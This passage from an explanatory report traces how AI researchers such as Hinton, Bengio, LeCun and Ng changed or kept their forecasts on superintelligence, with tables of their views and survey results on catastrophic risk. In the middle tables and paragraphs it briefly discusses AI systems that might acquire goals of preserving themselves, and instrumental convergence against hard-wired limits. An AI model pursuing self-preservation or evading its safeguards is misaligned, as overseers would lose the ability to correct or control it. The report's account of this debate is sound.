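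| Atkinson: full autonomy "more like a century than a decade" away | December 2015 | Undecided, though AI agents already do long tasks unsupervised |
| Walsh: human-level machines at least 50 years away | July 2017 | Runs to 2067 |
| Ng: hundreds or thousands of years | February 2015 and March 2017 | Undecided |

The reasons given for the long forecasts have proved less accurate than the dates. In 2016 Etzioni said that no program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, as a ten-year-old can. His institute had offered a $50,000 prize for software that could take an eighth-grade science test, and none of the more than 780 teams scored above 60 percent. Language models now do both easily. By late 2026 AI agents could finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

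Ng had argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and he was partly right. Today's language models rely on the transformer, a new neural network design that Google researchers published in June 2017, only three months after Ng had repeated his forecast. But transformers are still neural networks that learn from large amounts of data, the approach whose limits he had emphasized. Etzioni's "decades away if not centuries" was a safer forecast because it covered such a wide range of dates.

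This shows that AI's lack of an ability in 2015 was poor evidence that the ability was a long way off. It doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, and the AAAI fellows were right that it would not arrive within ten years. Bostrom's argument for wide uncertainty has held up better than either Legg's date or Ng's estimate of centuries.

### Who has changed their mind, and why

Of the six researchers that reporters quoted most, Hinton and Bengio have moved furthest toward Bostrom's view. In May 2023, both signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Krueger says he initiated the statement.

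| Researcher | Most recent dated view in the sources | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | September 2026: Axios gives his estimate of extinction from AI as 10 to 20 percent | Language models proved more capable than he had expected, in LeCun's account |
| Bengio | October 2025: companies could bring about human extinction | Machines may acquire goals of preserving themselves |
| LeCun | 2023: fears of extinction are "preposterous" | Intelligence brings no wish to dominate, and engineers can build in limits |
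| Ng | March 2017: superintelligence is centuries or more away; in May 2026 he also rejected alarm about jobs | Existing methods do not lead there |
| Etzioni | 2018: worry about superintelligence is a fringe position | AI is a tool |
| Brooks | September 2016: no imminent threat, as a member of the Stanford panel | No machines with lasting goals of their own in prospect |

The entries for Etzioni and Brooks are too old to show what they think in 2026, and Ng's remark about jobs does not show whether he has changed his mind about superintelligence. In these statements, none of the six cites the 2014 and 2015 warnings as a reason for changing or keeping his view.

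The best explanation of Hinton's change of mind comes from LeCun, who disagreed with his new view. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said Hinton thought language models were smarter than he himself believed, and so had realized "all of a sudden" that superintelligent machines were something to worry about. Krueger, who had spent years arguing with colleagues, also thinks the field's next big change after 2016 came from language models rather than a shift in its culture. Severin Field notes that ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 significantly changed how researchers in a large survey saw progress toward human-level machines.

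Language models can't be the whole explanation, because LeCun watched the same progress. He admitted their success had surprised him, but he considered them an "off-ramp" from the road to human intelligence. He also argued that the desire to dominate belongs to social species, and that orangutans are intelligent without it. He said engineers would make AI safe, as they had airliners, and would do so by hard-wiring objectives that the system could not violate.

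In 2012 Bostrom described instrumental convergence, which offers an answer to the orangutan example because it requires no desire to dominate. LeCun knew of this argument but thought competent engineers would build in the obvious safeguards. The two therefore disagree mainly about how hard it is to specify a safe objective. Better machines made this dispute more urgent for Hinton and Bengio but did not settle it.

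The early publicity may still have affected what happened later. By the time language models alarmed Hinton and Bengio, there was already a literature on controlling advanced AI and a group of researchers who knew it, some of them supported by Musk's grants. Krueger is the most direct link between the two periods, because he argued with Bengio in 2015 and started the statement that Bengio signed in 2023. The publicity plausibly made it easier for worried researchers to speak up. But Krueger and Russell were both concerned before Musk, Hawking or Gates had issued a warning, and no one can say how much more slowly the field would have grown without the three men.

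Surveys show that the profession takes extreme outcomes seriously but is mostly occupied with other things. Field cites the large AI Impacts survey of machine learning authors, in which about 40 percent gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10 percent. In Field's own smaller sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought people generally overstated them and 42 percent thought machines capable of human-level science were too far away to worry about.

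Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of nearly 4,000 AI researchers, most of whom were preoccupied with everyday problems in how people use AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power, chosen by 23.5 percent. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems were chosen by 21.6 percent.

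These results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher can put the chance of an eventual catastrophe above 10 percent and still name cyberattacks as the bigger worry for the next five years.
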